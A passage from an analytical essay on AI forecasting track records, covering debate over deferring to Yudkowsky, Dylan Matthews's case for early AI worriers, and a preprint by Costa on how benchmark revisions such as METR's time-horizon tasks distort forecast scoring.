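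Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that judging people by a list of their mistaken forecasts rewards them for keeping quiet. He argued that people who escape such a list have mostly never made a big claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers. If two researchers are each right 70% of the time, but one makes forty public predictions and the other makes two, a critic can expect to find twelve mistakes by the first and fewer than one by the second.

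Garfinkel answered that having important ideas early and giving accurate probabilities are separate abilities, and that he was questioning only the second. Rohin Shah, another researcher, added that the exact number can matter a great deal to funders. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in half of them if the chance is 50%. (Shah had heard the 99.99% figure secondhand.) Ngo replied that funders should ask what Yudkowsky's whole worldview recommends, after allowing for his overconfidence, and weigh it against other worldviews.

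Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't adequately supported his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, and said he might drop one of the examples. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a strong bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He rejected the comparison of the 1999 prediction to a silly school essay, because few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to deal with it. This is a good reason to consider the prediction relevant, though a comparison with other people is still missing.

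### Matthews's case for the people who worried early

Dylan Matthews argues the opposite in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Matthews, a former journalist, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and then wrote an article criticizing how much its participants worried about AI. He now says he was plainly wrong and trusts that community much more. He also discloses that he works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of the people he praises.

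Matthews's evidence includes three people he met at the conference. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and he is presumably more likely to remember those who became prominent. He acknowledges that Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working full-time on AI safety.

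For numerical forecasts, Matthews relies on Cotra, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Leopold Aschenbrenner. He calls Cotra's and Wildeford's predictions for 2025 "very, very accurate", apart from revenue. They came 3rd and 14th out of 413 in the survey, so they did well compared with others who answered the same questions. But Matthews cited them after the results were known. If he could have cited any of twenty well-known forecasters, and the rankings were pure luck, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least two of the twenty would finish in the top 14. Cotra and Wildeford probably do have skill, but their ranks are weaker evidence of it than if he had named the pair in 2024.

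Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is heading for $650 to $700 billion, which would be 25% to 35% above the forecast. He counts this in Aschenbrenner's favour because critics had thought the forecast far too high. That is reasonable, but someone could also use the same figures to argue that even enthusiasts underestimate AI.

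Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions often went badly wrong. Before the results came in, an outsider might have had trouble telling the two groups apart. Someone deciding in advance whether to trust small groups with strange ideas about technology would need to include both in the sample. Matthews admits that members of the AI community disagree widely, and a group with many different views is likely to contain somebody who turns out to be right.

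His conclusion is more modest than his title. He is still extremely skeptical when he hears that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea without listening. His examples are enough to justify listening, but not to justify accepting the growth forecast, which concerns a different kind of event from benchmark scores or investment.

### When the measuring instrument changes

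A forecast's measured accuracy can also change when someone revises the reported result or the test itself. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result for 2025 as 66.3% and later as 72.6%, which doubled the error of the 60% forecast. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, after the forecast was made.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, Costa (2026) examined how often the public evidence has such breaks. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. For seven systems that METR had measured on both the original version of its time-horizon tasks and version 1.1, he compared the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale where each step is a doubling. The line relating new results to old ones had a slope of about 1.2, so the revision widened the gaps between weaker and stronger systems. The slope would have been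 1 if the revision had multiplied every system's result by the same factor.

A change in the test tasks can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI's time horizon will rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, and that she would have been exactly right on the old tasks. If one hour on the old tasks is still one hour on the new ones, the same progress measures as about 4.8 doublings, or a rise to about 28 hours. Her critics will say that she underestimated AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland cited METR's new tasks among their reasons for moving their dates earlier in April 2026, so some of that change may come from the new tasks rather than from faster progress. The new tasks may still be the better measure.

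Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Costa's slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which would put the new result between 17 and 47 hours. He calculates that a revision would need about 31 systems measured on both versions to reliably detect a 10% change in slope. His method also assumes that the old measurements contain no error. He did not rescore any past forecasts.

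Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample came from METR's programme. His sample doesn't cover every result, but Cotra, Greenblatt and *AI 2027* all rely on METR's figures too. If those figures are too high or too low, all of their forecasts will look better or worse together, and several seemingly independent successes or failures will really be one.

Costa recommends that forecasters state which version of a test they mean, how to convert results if the test changes, and how they will score the forecast, but few do. When Cotra predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, she knew that METR would have to create new tasks to measure it. She wrote that this would somewhat change the mix of tasks, and that she wasn't "thinking too hard about that now".
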